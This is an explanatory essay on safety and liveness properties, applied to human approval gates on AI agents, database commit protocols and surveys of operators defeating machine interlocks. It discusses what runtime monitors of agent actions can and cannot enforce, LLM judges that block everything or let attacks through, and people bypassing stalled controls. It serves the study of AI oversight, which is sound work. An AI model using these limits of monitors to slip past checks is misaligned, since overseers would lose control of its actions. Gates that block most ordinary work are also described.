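# Liveness guarantees and whether safety controls survive deployment

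## What are safety and liveness, and when does a safety control stall?

In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The distinction comes from 1970s work on programs that run at the same time and share resources. It applies to any control that can stop an action, including a guard on a machine, an alert in hospital prescribing software, or an approval step for the actions of an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, such as running code or editing records). A control can always meet its safety requirement and still leave people unable to work. If they bypass it or switch it off, they lose its protection.

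### A gate on a Friday evening

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its customer database on condition that a person approves each change. At six on a Friday evening, the agent has an accurate correction ready. Without it, some customers will get the same invoice twice on Saturday. An approval gate (a gate is a control that decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect) holds the change and sends a request to the reviewer, who went home at half past five. An engineer who needs the correction is waiting for it.

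Developers can build this gate with LangGraph, a toolkit for AI agents. LangChain, the company behind the toolkit, documents approval of a database change as a typical use of the pause function. When the program pauses, it saves its place and "waits indefinitely until you resume execution". A program that pauses on a Friday evening will probably wait until Monday morning, but nothing in the gate ensures that it resumes then.

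### The two definitions

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety properties from liveness properties because they require different proof techniques. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a program given correct input never stops with the wrong output. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program does stop. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

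The exact definition of liveness came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, one after each step; if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property $P$ is then simply a set of executions, the acceptable ones. Write $\sigma$ for an execution and $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states. $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

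$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P.$$

In words: when an execution breaks the requirement, some finite opening stretch has already broken it, and no continuation $\beta$ can repair the damage. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite stretch $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\ \alpha\,\beta \in P.$$

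It is never too late.

For the gate, the safety requirement is that no change takes effect without the reviewer's prior approval. If an unapproved change goes through at 18:04, the log up to 18:04 proves the breach, and an approval at 18:10 does not undo it. The liveness requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer, which Alpern and Schneider call "guaranteed service". With $\Box$ for "always" and $\Diamond$ for "eventually", it reads

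$$\Box(\textit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{answer}).$$

Saturday's log contains no answer, but that does not prove that this property has been violated, and neither will next year's log. The engineer may well know that no answer will come, for instance because the reviewer has resigned and nobody else has the right to answer. Lamport similarly says in his tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* that someone who knows an algorithm can sometimes infer that it will never finish, but that watching it run for any finite time cannot prove this.

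### Splitting the gate's specification

Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) gives a compact version of the proof. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$. It consists of the executions whose every finite prefix can be extended to an execution in $P$. Let $L$ contain everything in $P$ and everything outside $\bar P$. Then $\bar P \cap L = P$. The set $L$ is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in $L$. If a prefix has a continuation in $P$, that continuation is also in $L$. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside $\bar P$ and are therefore in $L$.

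The company's rule for the gate might be to hold each change until the reviewer has answered, and to carry it out only if the answer is yes. The safety half is that no change takes effect without a prior yes. The liveness half can be stated as "every request eventually gets an answer". (The $L$ of the proof is a little more permissive, since it also admits executions in which an unapproved change has gone through, but the intersection with the safety half is the same.) The word "until" combines the two halves. Alpern and Schneider use it as an example of a mixed property, since it requires that one event eventually occur and that nothing of the wrong sort come before it. If the gate waits indefinitely, the software enforces only the safety half, and liveness depends on the reviewer answering.

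Safety and liveness need separate evidence. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) matched each property to its own kind of proof. A proof of safety needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the gate, that means inspecting the code to confirm that no path to the database skips the check. A proof of liveness needs some quantity that can fall only finitely many times before the good thing happens, such as a place in a queue or the hours left until a deputy's shift. The gate has no such quantity when the reviewer is at home and there is no deputy.

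### The gate that refuses everything

Lamport's tutorial opens with a remark about mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never be in their critical sections at once. A critical section is a part of a program that only one process may execute at a time, such as an update to a shared account balance. An algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section. Similarly, a gate that blocks everything is perfectly safe because it never lets an unapproved change through.

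This holds for safety properties in general. Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that ruling out more executions can never break a safety property, even when the policy permits no executions at all. So if the gate is judged only by its count of unapproved changes, every tightening will seem harmless, even one that stops all work. In Schneider's example, a policy forbids a seller to do anything after a customer has paid except provide the service. The seller can comply by doing nothing. A gate on an AI agent has the same limit. It can prevent a wrong action but, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) observes, it cannot force a right one.

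The liveness half has a loophole of its own. A gate that answers "no" to every request within a second gives everybody an answer. It satisfies both halves of the specification, and the invoice correction still never reaches the database. To close the loophole the company would have to demand that every acceptable change eventually take effect, which is harder to promise, because somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable, and that was the reviewer's job in the first place. A progress guarantee, meaning a stated promise, with its assumptions, that legitimate work will continue or get a definite answer, can therefore be strong or weak. The weak kind at least lets the engineer stop waiting and try something else. (A gate that approves everything passes all these liveness tests, of course, and fails as a gate.)

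A guarantee also has to specify whose progress it covers. Lamport's tutorial distinguishes an algorithm in which some waiting process always gets in from one in which every waiting process gets in. A simple algorithm in the tutorial guarantees entry to process 0 but not to process 1. Another uses a semaphore, a single token that a process must hold to enter. An automatic checker finds an execution of this algorithm in which one process waits forever while others enter and leave.

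In the office example, the reviewer comes back on Monday, finds new requests arriving all day, and always takes the newest. Anyone watching the gate sees regular approvals, but Friday's correction is never reviewed. Whether a promise of progress covers that correction depends on an assumption about fairness. Weak fairness requires a step to happen if it stays possible without a break. Strong fairness requires it to happen if it becomes possible again and again, even with breaks in between. Friday's correction can be answered each time the reviewer is free, but not while the reviewer is handling another request, so only strong fairness guarantees an answer. Lamport advises implementers to know when a liveness property depends on strong fairness. For a gate with a human reviewer, the assumption is about the order in which one person handles requests.

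### "Eventually" and "within an hour"

Now change one phrase, and require an answer within an hour. Computer scientists call this bounded response, and a catalogue entry titled *Bounded Response* writes it with a time limit on the diamond. With time in minutes, the gate's version is

$$\Box(\textit{request} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 60}\,\textit{answer}).$$

The requirement to answer a request within sixty minutes is a safety property, although it sounds like a promise of progress. If the engineer's log at seven o'clock shows a request that has gone unanswered for more than sixty minutes, that finite record proves the breach, and an answer at eight will not repair it. Lamport gives a deliberately absurd example of a safety property, "this happens in less than a billion years". Schneider draws the same distinction for access to a shared resource. Guaranteeing that nobody is denied access for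 longer than a fixed maximum waiting time is a safety property, but guaranteeing only that nobody is denied it forever is not.

This classification depends on time progressing; *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) defines safety relative to an assumption such as this. Real clocks do reach seven, but if the clock in the model could approach seven without ever reaching it, an execution could run forever without an answer and no finite record would show the breach.

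The two promises differ in their practical value to the engineer. "Eventually" sets no deadline after which she can complain or call somebody else. It assures her only that the process won't be stuck forever. Lamport responds to the objection that such an assurance is useless by calling liveness a useful compromise. He argues that understanding why something must happen often helps a designer see whether it will happen quickly enough, and that discovering it need not happen is important because then no time limit can be guaranteed either. This helps whoever designs the gate, before anyone is waiting at it.

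With a limit of "within an hour", the engineer can show at a fixed moment that the deadline was missed, but she still may not get an answer. A gate cannot enforce a deadline just by blocking actions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains that it can observe the ticks of a clock but cannot prevent them. The deadline may also be long and the answer unwelcome. On GitHub, a platform where developers store and release software, a team can require a reviewer's approval before a job starts. If nobody approves the job within 30 days, it fails automatically, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, so the response is bounded but defaults to refusal.

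### Four ways to be held up

A stall is a state in which a control holds up legitimate work with no limit on how long. The Friday correction enters a stall at six o'clock, and would have done so even if the reviewer had opened a laptop at twenty past, because nothing limited the wait. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* also describes a wait timer, which holds a job for a fixed period that the team chooses, from one minute to 43,200 minutes (30 days). A 30-day wait could be ruinous, but it is a delay rather than a stall because everyone knows when it ends and can plan around it, whereas the engineer on Friday has to decide again every few minutes whether to go on waiting.

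This makes stalls awkward to study. A twenty-minute stall may do less harm than a week's delay, and researchers cannot tell from waiting times alone whether people faced a stall or a delay.

Repeated interruption is a different burden from delay. If the reviewer is back at the desk and answers every request in ten seconds, but the agent makes forty requests in an afternoon, every answer arrives well within the hour. The requests still take up the reviewer's attention, and a guarantee about how quickly each answer arrives does not reduce that burden.

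In a false block, the reviewer mistakes the correct change for an error and refuses it. The engineer has a definite answer, so she can argue or rewrite the change. Only the stronger requirement, that acceptable changes eventually take effect, has failed. But if she has nobody to appeal to, she may be no better off than in a stall.

A deadline or a deputy fixes stalls, fewer requests fix interruptions, and better judgement fixes false blocks. If false blocks are the reason people remove controls, guaranteeing prompt answers won't solve the problem.

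### When no decision comes

The gate on Friday is fail-closed, so it blocks the action when it cannot reach a decision. A fail-open gate would allow the action. If the company had set the gate to fail open at seven, the customers would have received one invoice each, but a wrong change would also have gone through. A fail-closed gate does not have to stall, since GitHub's 30-day rule also fails closed but ends the wait. What a gate should do when a deadline passes is a separate design question.

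Waiting carries a safety risk too. LangChain's documentation advises developers to reread outside facts such as prices, stock and policies after a long pause and before acting, because they may have changed. If a reviewer approves Friday's correction on Monday, after the database has changed, the correction may do harm even though it meets the formal safety requirement, since the log shows that approval came first.

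People may also stop waiting and bypass the control, which means they continue their work around it while it formally stays in place. By default, GitHub lets administrators override the protection rules. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator clicks "Start all waiting jobs", enters a comment, and confirms that they understand the consequences. The override doesn't change the gate's settings. A team can disallow it, but the engineer may have a cruder bypass, such as typing the correction into the database under her own password, where there is no field for a comment.

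Removal means the people in charge of a control switch it off, withdraw it or weaken it. The company might delete the approval requirement, or keep it only for changes that touch more than a thousand records. Bypass, unlike removal, doesn't show up in the gate's settings, so an auditor who counts installed gates will count a bypassed one as working.

### Three claims to test

None of the mathematics predicts what the engineer will do at seven o'clock. The case for building progress guarantees into safety controls rests on three further claims:

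- Stalling leads to bypass or removal. Call this the bypass claim.
- Controls that carry a progress guarantee last longer than controls that do not. This is the durability claim.
- AI controls should therefore carry progress guarantees. This is the design claim.

People might abandon controls because of false blocks, constant interruptions, or the effort of complying even when everything works. These causes are likely to occur together in any real workplace, so good evidence for the bypass claim would have to separate them.

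The durability claim does not follow from the bypass claim. An engineer who would bypass a gate with no deadline might also bypass one with a one-hour deadline if the invoices go out in forty minutes. A control can also last for reasons unrelated to progress, such as a legal requirement or regular inspection. Testing the durability claim requires comparing similar controls with and without a liveness guarantee, or at least a record of what happened after somebody added one.

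The design claim is a recommendation, so it needs the other two and also an estimate of how much safety the guarantee gives up. Some guarantees give up little, such as a deputy reviewer at weekends or a prompt refusal that frees the engineer to try something else. Others keep work moving by failing open, and a gate that opens by itself at seven every evening may well stay installed for years while letting through the changes it was meant to stop.

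## Can a control that only blocks actions guarantee that work continues?

A control that can only block actions cannot guarantee that work continues, because it can enforce only safety properties. Schneider proved this for monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls work this way, and so does the part of an operating system that checks who may open a file. The approval gate on the customer database holds only one change and lets the rest of the program keep running, but it has the same limit.

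The proof relies on such a monitor having only a record of the steps so far. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow an unacceptable stretch of execution on the chance that a later step will correct it. Any rejection comes after finitely many steps, so every execution the monitor rejects has a finite opening stretch that already breaks the policy. This is the defining feature of a safety property.

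Several monitors running side by side enforce all their policies at once, so a company can add a second gate without weakening the first. But each added gate can delay work or stop it. If a change has to pass ten gates in a row and each takes up to an hour, the engineer may wait ten hours, and if any gate has no reviewer, the change stalls.

### Deadlines and clocks

A one-hour deadline is a safety property, but blocking actions cannot enforce it because time passes anyway. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps instead of seconds, since it can halt the program before the limit is reached. Halting satisfies the limit, but the person waiting still gets nothing.

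Basin and colleagues showed that, in general, a monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can prevent. One of their example policies forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. Another requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and a monitor can't enforce it. If three clock ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the policy hasn't been violated yet, so a monitor that leaves acceptable executions alone must let the system continue. The fourth tick violates the policy, and the monitor can't block a clock tick.

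A gate that can also start actions can do so before a deadline passes. This field is usually called *runtime enforcement*, and *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes enforcers that insert events between two ticks. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) distinguishes actions that an enforcer can cause from those it can only suppress, and the distinction depends on what the system's interface allows. At 18:59 on Friday, the gate's software could issue a refusal or page a deputy, but it could not produce the reviewer's judgement. So a gate can guarantee some answer within the hour if an automatic refusal counts as one, but not an answer from a person who has looked at the change.

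### Holding work back and releasing it later

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert other actions. It mostly works by holding back the program's actions while reporting to the program that each one succeeded. Once the sequence has become acceptable, the automaton releases them all.

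This is enough to enforce some liveness properties. One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. An edit automaton enforces it by holding back all the program's work until the audit step arrives. The properties within its reach are, apart from a corner case, the computable ones that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. For every infinite execution $\sigma$, a renewal property $P$ satisfies

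$$\sigma \in P \iff \text{infinitely many finite prefixes of } \sigma \text{ are in } P.$$

An acceptable execution, in other words, keeps coming back to points where it could stop and still be acceptable. (The empty execution has to count as acceptable as well, or the automaton would have nothing safe to fall back on.)

Work continues under such a monitor only if the program eventually performs the audit. If it never does, the automaton releases nothing, so no work goes unaudited. The automaton has then enforced a liveness property even though the program has made no progress.

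The method fails when obligations overlap, even if every obligation is eventually met. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the current one. Each file gets closed, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it can release the batch. The same problem arises in a busy office that always has at least one invoice open.

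The pretence also works only for actions that can be delayed. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply, and then decide that the email should not be sent. Ligatti and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, along with actions whose effect depends on timing and actions that need a secret key the monitor lacks.

### Ray's theorem about AI agents

AI agents take many actions that can't be delayed or undone, such as sending email and moving money. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies a gate placed in front of such actions can enforce. The gate has access to the actions that have already taken effect and the one the agent now proposes. It can allow the proposed action, block it, or substitute another.

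Ray sets two tests for a gate. It is *sound* if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the policy in any finite stretch. It is *transparent* if an agent whose proposals all comply with the policy gets every one of them through, unaltered and at once. A gate can pass the first test by blocking everything, or the second by allowing everything. For any policy that permits at least one sequence of actions, Theorem 1 shows that a gate passing both tests exists if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise when a sequence has broken the policy. The theorem assumes the gate has perfect information about each proposal, such as whether an email really contains personal data.

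If the policy is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by tracking the sequence and refusing any action that would make it bad. For the converse, suppose that a gate is both sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence $x$ violates the policy, although every finite prefix of it can be extended to an acceptable sequence. Suppose the agent proposes $x$ one action at a time. When it proposes $x_t$, some acceptable sequence $z^{(t)}$ begins with the same $t$ actions, and a transparent gate must allow all of $z^{(t)}$. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it must also allow $x_t$. This holds for every $t$, so the gate allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness.

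Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate must decide about the first payment immediately. If it blocks the payment, it may obstruct an agent that was going to confirm. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the money will already be gone. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but in many real systems the payment itself triggers the confirmation, so the automaton would hold the payment forever.

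The theorem still applies if the gate randomises its decisions or uses substitution. Ray treats escalation to a human as a special case of substitution in which the human always returns a safe action, and makes no claim about a human who errs. That assumption is hard to meet in practice because the human may not be available to respond, for example on a Friday evening.

The Friday gate passes both of Ray's tests, soundness and transparency. Its policy is that no change takes effect without approval. The agent's correction has no approval, so under the letter of the policy it is not compliant, and transparency does not require the gate to let it through. The gate can hold the correction indefinitely and remain sound and transparent. An evaluation that reported only these two properties would miss the stall.

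A mechanism can enforce more if it knows what a program might do next as well as what it has done so far, which is why Schneider excluded tools that analyse a program before it runs from his analysis. *Soteria* (2026) applies this idea to agents. The agent plans before it acts, and software checks that every path to completion in the plan includes the required follow-ups. For example, one rule in its tests requires an agent that writes a file to read it back later. An ordinary guardrail can block the write, but it can't make the later read happen. Soteria checks that the plan includes the read, and checks again at the end of the task for anything outstanding. On the Toolathlon benchmark, it recorded no violations with any of four models, though the agents completed only 9 to 19% of the tasks. The guarantee still depends on the plan running to its end, so if the agent crashes just after the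 write, the file isn't read back. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates runtime monitors as the most practical protection for agents at present, but finds that their guarantees extend only one step or a few steps ahead.

### An error limit that a useless gate can meet

Real gates don't have perfect information. They rely on a judge, often another language model, that gives each proposed action a suspicion score, and they block whatever scores above a threshold. Ray shows how to choose the threshold so that a safety figure comes with a proof. Collect known violations, score them, and set the threshold so that each violation has a chance of at most $\delta/H$ of slipping through, where $H$ is the number of steps in a task. The chance that a whole task lets any violation through is then at most

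$$H \cdot \frac{\delta}{H} = \delta.$$

The proof holds only if the violations in the collection are representative of future ones, and it doesn't limit how much acceptable work the gate blocks. A gate that blocks everything meets any limit on missed violations, because it lets none through.

This happened in Ray's own tests, in which 23 judges scored 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. At a limit of 5%, calibration set every judge's threshold to block everything, probably because the sample was too small. Each calibration used half of the malicious instructions, 17 or 18, and the standard method adds one hypothetical miss to the observed count. Even a judge that caught all 18 would get a certified miss rate of 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is over the limit. At a limit of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, no longer blocked everything, but it still blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions.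 More examples of violations would help, although a company whose agents rarely misbehave may have trouble collecting them.

Ray also ran an agent through 949 test episodes with each of two gates and with none. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and affected the agent's work very little, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which was not significantly fewer than with no gate. Blocking also changed what the agent tried next. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when it was there. A company therefore can't work out from an ungated agent's logs how much work a gate will prevent. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), gates intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, and the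 agents often failed to find an acceptable alternative before they ran out of turns.

### Two-phase commit

Databases have lived with a stalling safety control for decades. Suppose that the invoice correction has to change both the customer database and a separate billing database, and that changing only one of them would be worse than changing neither. Two-phase commit is the classic protocol for this. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it with one coordinator and any number of participants, here the two databases:

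1. The customer database gets its half of the change ready, saves it so that a restart cannot lose it, and tells the coordinator that it is prepared. It keeps the affected records locked.
2. The coordinator asks the billing database to prepare.
3. The billing database does the same and reports that it is prepared.
4. With both reports in hand, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells both databases.
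5. Both make the change permanent and release their locks.

Before it reports, a database can abandon the change on its own, for instance because it has waited too long. After it reports, it can no longer do so. Its report counts as a vote, and it has to accept the result.

Now the coordinator crashes after both databases have voted, and neither has heard the result. The billing database can't safely commit or abort, because the coordinator may have decided the opposite and the customer database may already be acting on that decision. In Teradata's *In-Doubt Resolution*, a manual for one commercial database, a participant in this position is "in-doubt" and must wait. The locks stay on while it waits, so other work that needs those records stops too.

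Nothing unsafe has happened. The two databases still agree because neither has acted, and neither will act until somebody repairs the coordinator. Gray and Lamport mention a trivial way to avoid the wait, which is for every participant to abort every time. But then no transaction would ever commit, just as a gate that refuses every action lets no work through.

### Heuristic decisions

Database vendors let a blocked participant proceed by making a "heuristic decision," which is a guess at the coordinator's decision. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* explains that participants may stay blocked indefinitely, and that "some applications and participants cannot tolerate this blocking." A participant that has already voted may therefore decide alone whether to commit or undo its part, record the choice and continue. If the coordinator returns with the same decision, the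 guess does no harm.

IBM's *Results of a heuristic rollback* describes a case where the participant's decision differs from the coordinator's. The participant undoes its part of the work and frees the locks, and then the coordinator instructs all participants to commit. In the invoice example, the customer database would hold the corrected record and the billing database the old one, which is the inconsistency the protocol was meant to prevent. Red Hat calls this a mixed outcome, and uses "heuristic hazard" for cases where the outcome of some updates is unknown. Administrators usually have to resolve these cases by hand.

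An administrator can also force the decision. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* allows this when the stuck transaction locks data that other work needs, when it ties up certain storage, or when repair would take unacceptably long. Otherwise, Oracle advises leaving the transaction to automatic recovery. Before forcing a decision, administrators should consult their counterparts at the other sites and look for a database that has already committed or undone its part, so that they can follow its decision. Oracle also shows how to limit the damage of a wrong guess. When a transaction moves an employee's record from one office to another, the program can attach advice to commit the insertion at the new office and undo the deletion at the old one. If both administrators follow the advice, the worst result is a duplicate record rather than a lost one.

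Heuristic decisions are a bypass in the strict sense, because the protocol stays in place while work goes on around it. They are unusually clean evidence for the bypass claim because two-phase commit produces no false blocks in this situation and asks nobody any questions. It only makes people wait, and vendors give that wait as their reason for the override. *Two-Phase Commit Optimizations* likewise explains that participants decide alone because they are holding valuable locks. But the manuals show only what vendors expected their customers to need, not how often administrators use the override. Oracle's conditions also suggest that people tolerate a wait with no fixed limit as long as it turns out short and nobody else needs the data.

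### Why a better protocol doesn't remove the stall

Perhaps two-phase commit is just badly designed. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that the trouble goes deeper. Take a group of processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of the two. Messages always arrive, intact and exactly once, but they may take any length of time. Processes may run at any speed, and they have no common clock, so none of them can tell a dead process from a slow one. The theorem is that no protocol can guarantee a decision in this setting if even one process might stop without warning. It holds even if only one process ever has to decide. (Both 0 and 1 must be possible results, which excludes the protocol that always picks 0.)

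The proof builds an endless run with no decision. A situation is *open* if the protocol could still end in either value, 0 or 1. The proof first shows that some starting situation is open. If none were, each set of starting values would lead to a fixed result. Changing the starting values one process at a time would then, at some point, flip the result from 0 to 1 when only one process $p$ changes its value. But $p$ might be dead from the start. The others must then decide without it, and since they never receive its value, they must reach the same result in both cases, which is a contradiction.

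Fischer and colleagues then show that, from any open situation, some order of events delivers any given waiting message and leaves the situation open. The argument resembles the first one. If the outcome always depended on a step by one particular process, the others could not decide without that process, and they have to be able to. Repeating this forever, taking the processes in turn and delivering the oldest message first, produces a run in which every message arrives, every process keeps working, and no process ever decides. The argument requires only that a failure be possible; nothing fails in this run.

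Every commit protocol of this kind therefore has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", a period when one delayed process can keep all the others waiting indefinitely.

The Friday gate stalls for a simpler reason, which is that its only reviewer has gone home. The theorem starts to matter when the company appoints a deputy, because the engineer can't tell a slow reviewer from one who has left for good. If the deputy says yes after twenty minutes while the reviewer is typing "no", the gate has two answers and needs a rule for choosing between them. Gray and Lamport make this complaint about earlier attempts to repair two-phase commit by replacing a crashed coordinator. A standard textbook account did not say what a participant should do when two processes both claim to be the coordinator, and preventing this is as hard as the original problem.

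### Progress once messages arrive in time

Fischer and colleagues took their theorem as a reason to look for more realistic assumptions about timing, not as proof that agreement is impossible in practice. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) supplied two. In the first, message delays have a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In the second, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

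In their protocols, no two correct processes ever decide on different values, however late the messages are, but a decision is certain only if messages eventually start arriving on time. This agreement has to hold even before then, because messages could still start arriving on time after a disagreement, and the protocol must be correct on every network where that happens. Messages need to stay on time only long enough for the protocol to finish. To survive $t$ crashed processes, the group needs at least $2t+1$ members. If the faulty ones may send false messages without signatures that would expose them, it needs at least $3t+1$.

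Gray and Lamport use the same approach to repair two-phase commit. Their protocol, Paxos Commit, has $2F+1$ coordinators and makes progress while at least $F+1$ are working. With three coordinators, any two are a majority. One acts as leader, and a decision stands once two have accepted it. If the leader stops responding, a new one first checks what two coordinators have accepted. Any two coordinators include at least one of the pair that settled an earlier decision, so the new leader finds that decision and must keep it. Two rival leaders can delay each other but cannot produce different results. The protocol sends more messages than two-phase commit. With $F=0$, it has one coordinator and becomes two-phase commit, whose progress depends on one machine staying up.

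Gray and Lamport include that condition in their guarantee. If enough of the network works properly for long enough, every participant in that part of the network will commit or abort. A gate on an AI agent could have a guarantee of the same form, that every request gets an answer within an hour, provided that one of two named reviewers is on shift, has time to read it, and receives the notification within five minutes. The company can check most of this at half past five on Friday, before anybody is waiting. If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the gate stays shut and no unapproved change goes through.

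An unconditional guarantee should worry a buyer more than a modest one. Either it depends on a condition that nobody has written down, or the gate meets it by automatically refusing actions or automatically letting them through.

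## How often do machine operators defeat safety devices, and why?

In 2004, German safety specialists estimated that more than a third of the safety devices on metalworking machines were defeated, either permanently or for particular jobs. Defeating a device, which is a form of bypass, means making it ineffective, for instance by bridging a switch. Operators did it mostly to work faster or to see what they were doing, but on many machines they had no other way to do a necessary job.

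### What an interlock blocks

A modern lathe or milling machine works behind a door that protects the operator from moving tools, flying chips and fragments of broken parts. An interlock connects the door to the machine's control. A common type has a switch on the frame and a metal tongue, the actuator, on the door. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, which allows the machine to run. If the door is opened, the control stops the dangerous movements or limits them to a low set-up speed. An operator who unscrews the tongue from the door and leaves it in the switch can run the machine at full speed with the door open.

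An interlock allows or blocks an action immediately and by a fixed rule, so nobody waits for a reviewer to decide. It can still stall work, because it will always block a job that needs the door open while the spindle runs fast.

A guard designed for normal production is most likely to get in the way during set-up, jam clearing and maintenance. During set-up, the operator has to bring the tool up to the workpiece and watch the gap between them. After clearing a jam, someone may need to see the machine move to find out what caused it. The guard keeps people away from these movements.

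### What the 37% figure measures

The best-known figure comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers. The study combined a general questionnaire with an examination of machines whose safety devices had been defeated. Most of the 940 general questionnaires came from people attending the insurers' training centres. About 65% of the answers came from labour inspectors and safety specialists, and the rest from other people in metalworking firms.

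The questionnaire asked experts to estimate what percentage of safety devices on machines were permanently defeated and what percentage were temporarily defeated. Apfeld and colleagues report average estimates of 14.11% and 22.72%, which add up to 36.83%. HVBG, which later became part of DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, announced the total as "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". But *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006), by project team members Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, describes it as a share of devices.

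The share of devices defeated can be lower than the share of machines affected, because a machine can have several devices. If ten machines have three guards each and operators defeat one guard on every machine, a third of the guards are defeated but all of the machines are affected.

The estimates also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 15 and 20 percentage points. Safety specialists who worked inside firms estimated about 32% in total, compared with the inspectors' 38%. The question did not set a period for "temporarily", so one respondent might have counted a switch bridged for ten minutes last year while another left it out. The figure is good evidence that defeating safety devices was common, but it is too rough to be a baseline for measuring small changes.

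### The survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV later asked 839 people similar questions. It recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), respondents estimated that safeguards were permanently defeated on 10% of machines and temporarily on 17.2%, or 27.2% in total.

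This lower figure doesn't show an improvement on 37%, because the two surveys measured different things. The earlier one asked about devices and covered metalworking, while the later one asked about machines in all sectors. For wood and metal firms, the later survey's estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that fewer machines were being defeated than ten years before, and 18.5% believed that more were, but the two surveys can't be used to check either belief.

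The survey also bears on the claim that controls last longer when they let work continue. When DGUV asked how often people defeat different kinds of safeguard, 45.4% of respondents answered "frequently" or "permanently" for movable guards, such as interlocked doors, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers hindering work less. They don't block the view, and they act only when somebody reaches into the danger zone. But they are also harder to defeat by simple means, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from letting work continue.

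Managers' attitudes are a rival explanation. Respondents who said that superiors tolerated the defeating of safety devices estimated that it affected 33% of machines, while other respondents estimated 22.9%. But each respondent supplied both answers, so those who saw a lot of defeating may have been more likely to conclude that managers tolerated it.

### Which jobs, and for what gain

For the second part of the 2006 study, inspectors filled in a detailed form for each machine with a defeated safety device that they found on a routine visit or that an employee pointed out, which produced 202 cases. The sample probably contains too many cases of visible tampering and too few software changes, and it has no comparison group of machines with intact devices.

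The two parts differ on when defeating is most common. When the general respondents were asked to choose three kinds of work from a list, 45% chose clearing faults at the machine and 40% chose setting up. On the 202 machines, setting up accounted for 101 cases, automatic operation for 100, and clearing faults at the machine for only 23.

Operators defeat safety devices even in automatic operation, when they should rarely need to reach in. One reason is that faults and small adjustments interrupt automatic runs. Another is that operators defeat a device for a particular job and don't restore it afterwards, so a ten-minute job with the door open may leave them unprotected for months. Apfeld and colleagues found that in 69% of cases a device defeated for a particular job stayed defeated in automatic operation, although nine in ten could quickly have been restored.

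The general respondents gave 1,605 reasons for defeating safety devices. Saving time, time pressure and higher output together made up 43% of them, and convenience another 15%. For the defeated machines, about a quarter of the answers on how defeating benefited the operator were faster work or higher productivity, and a similar share were a better view of the process. In just over 9% of cases, defeating was necessary for the work. Operators were supposed to complete this part of the form themselves, but did so in only 71 of the 202 cases. Inspectors completed it in 87, sometimes with an operator's help.

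Operators also rated the hazard created by defeating a safety device at 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to defeat the device, and in ten the machine arrived with the means to do it. Switch makers admitted privately that they sold far more actuators than switches.

### Impossible jobs and slow ones

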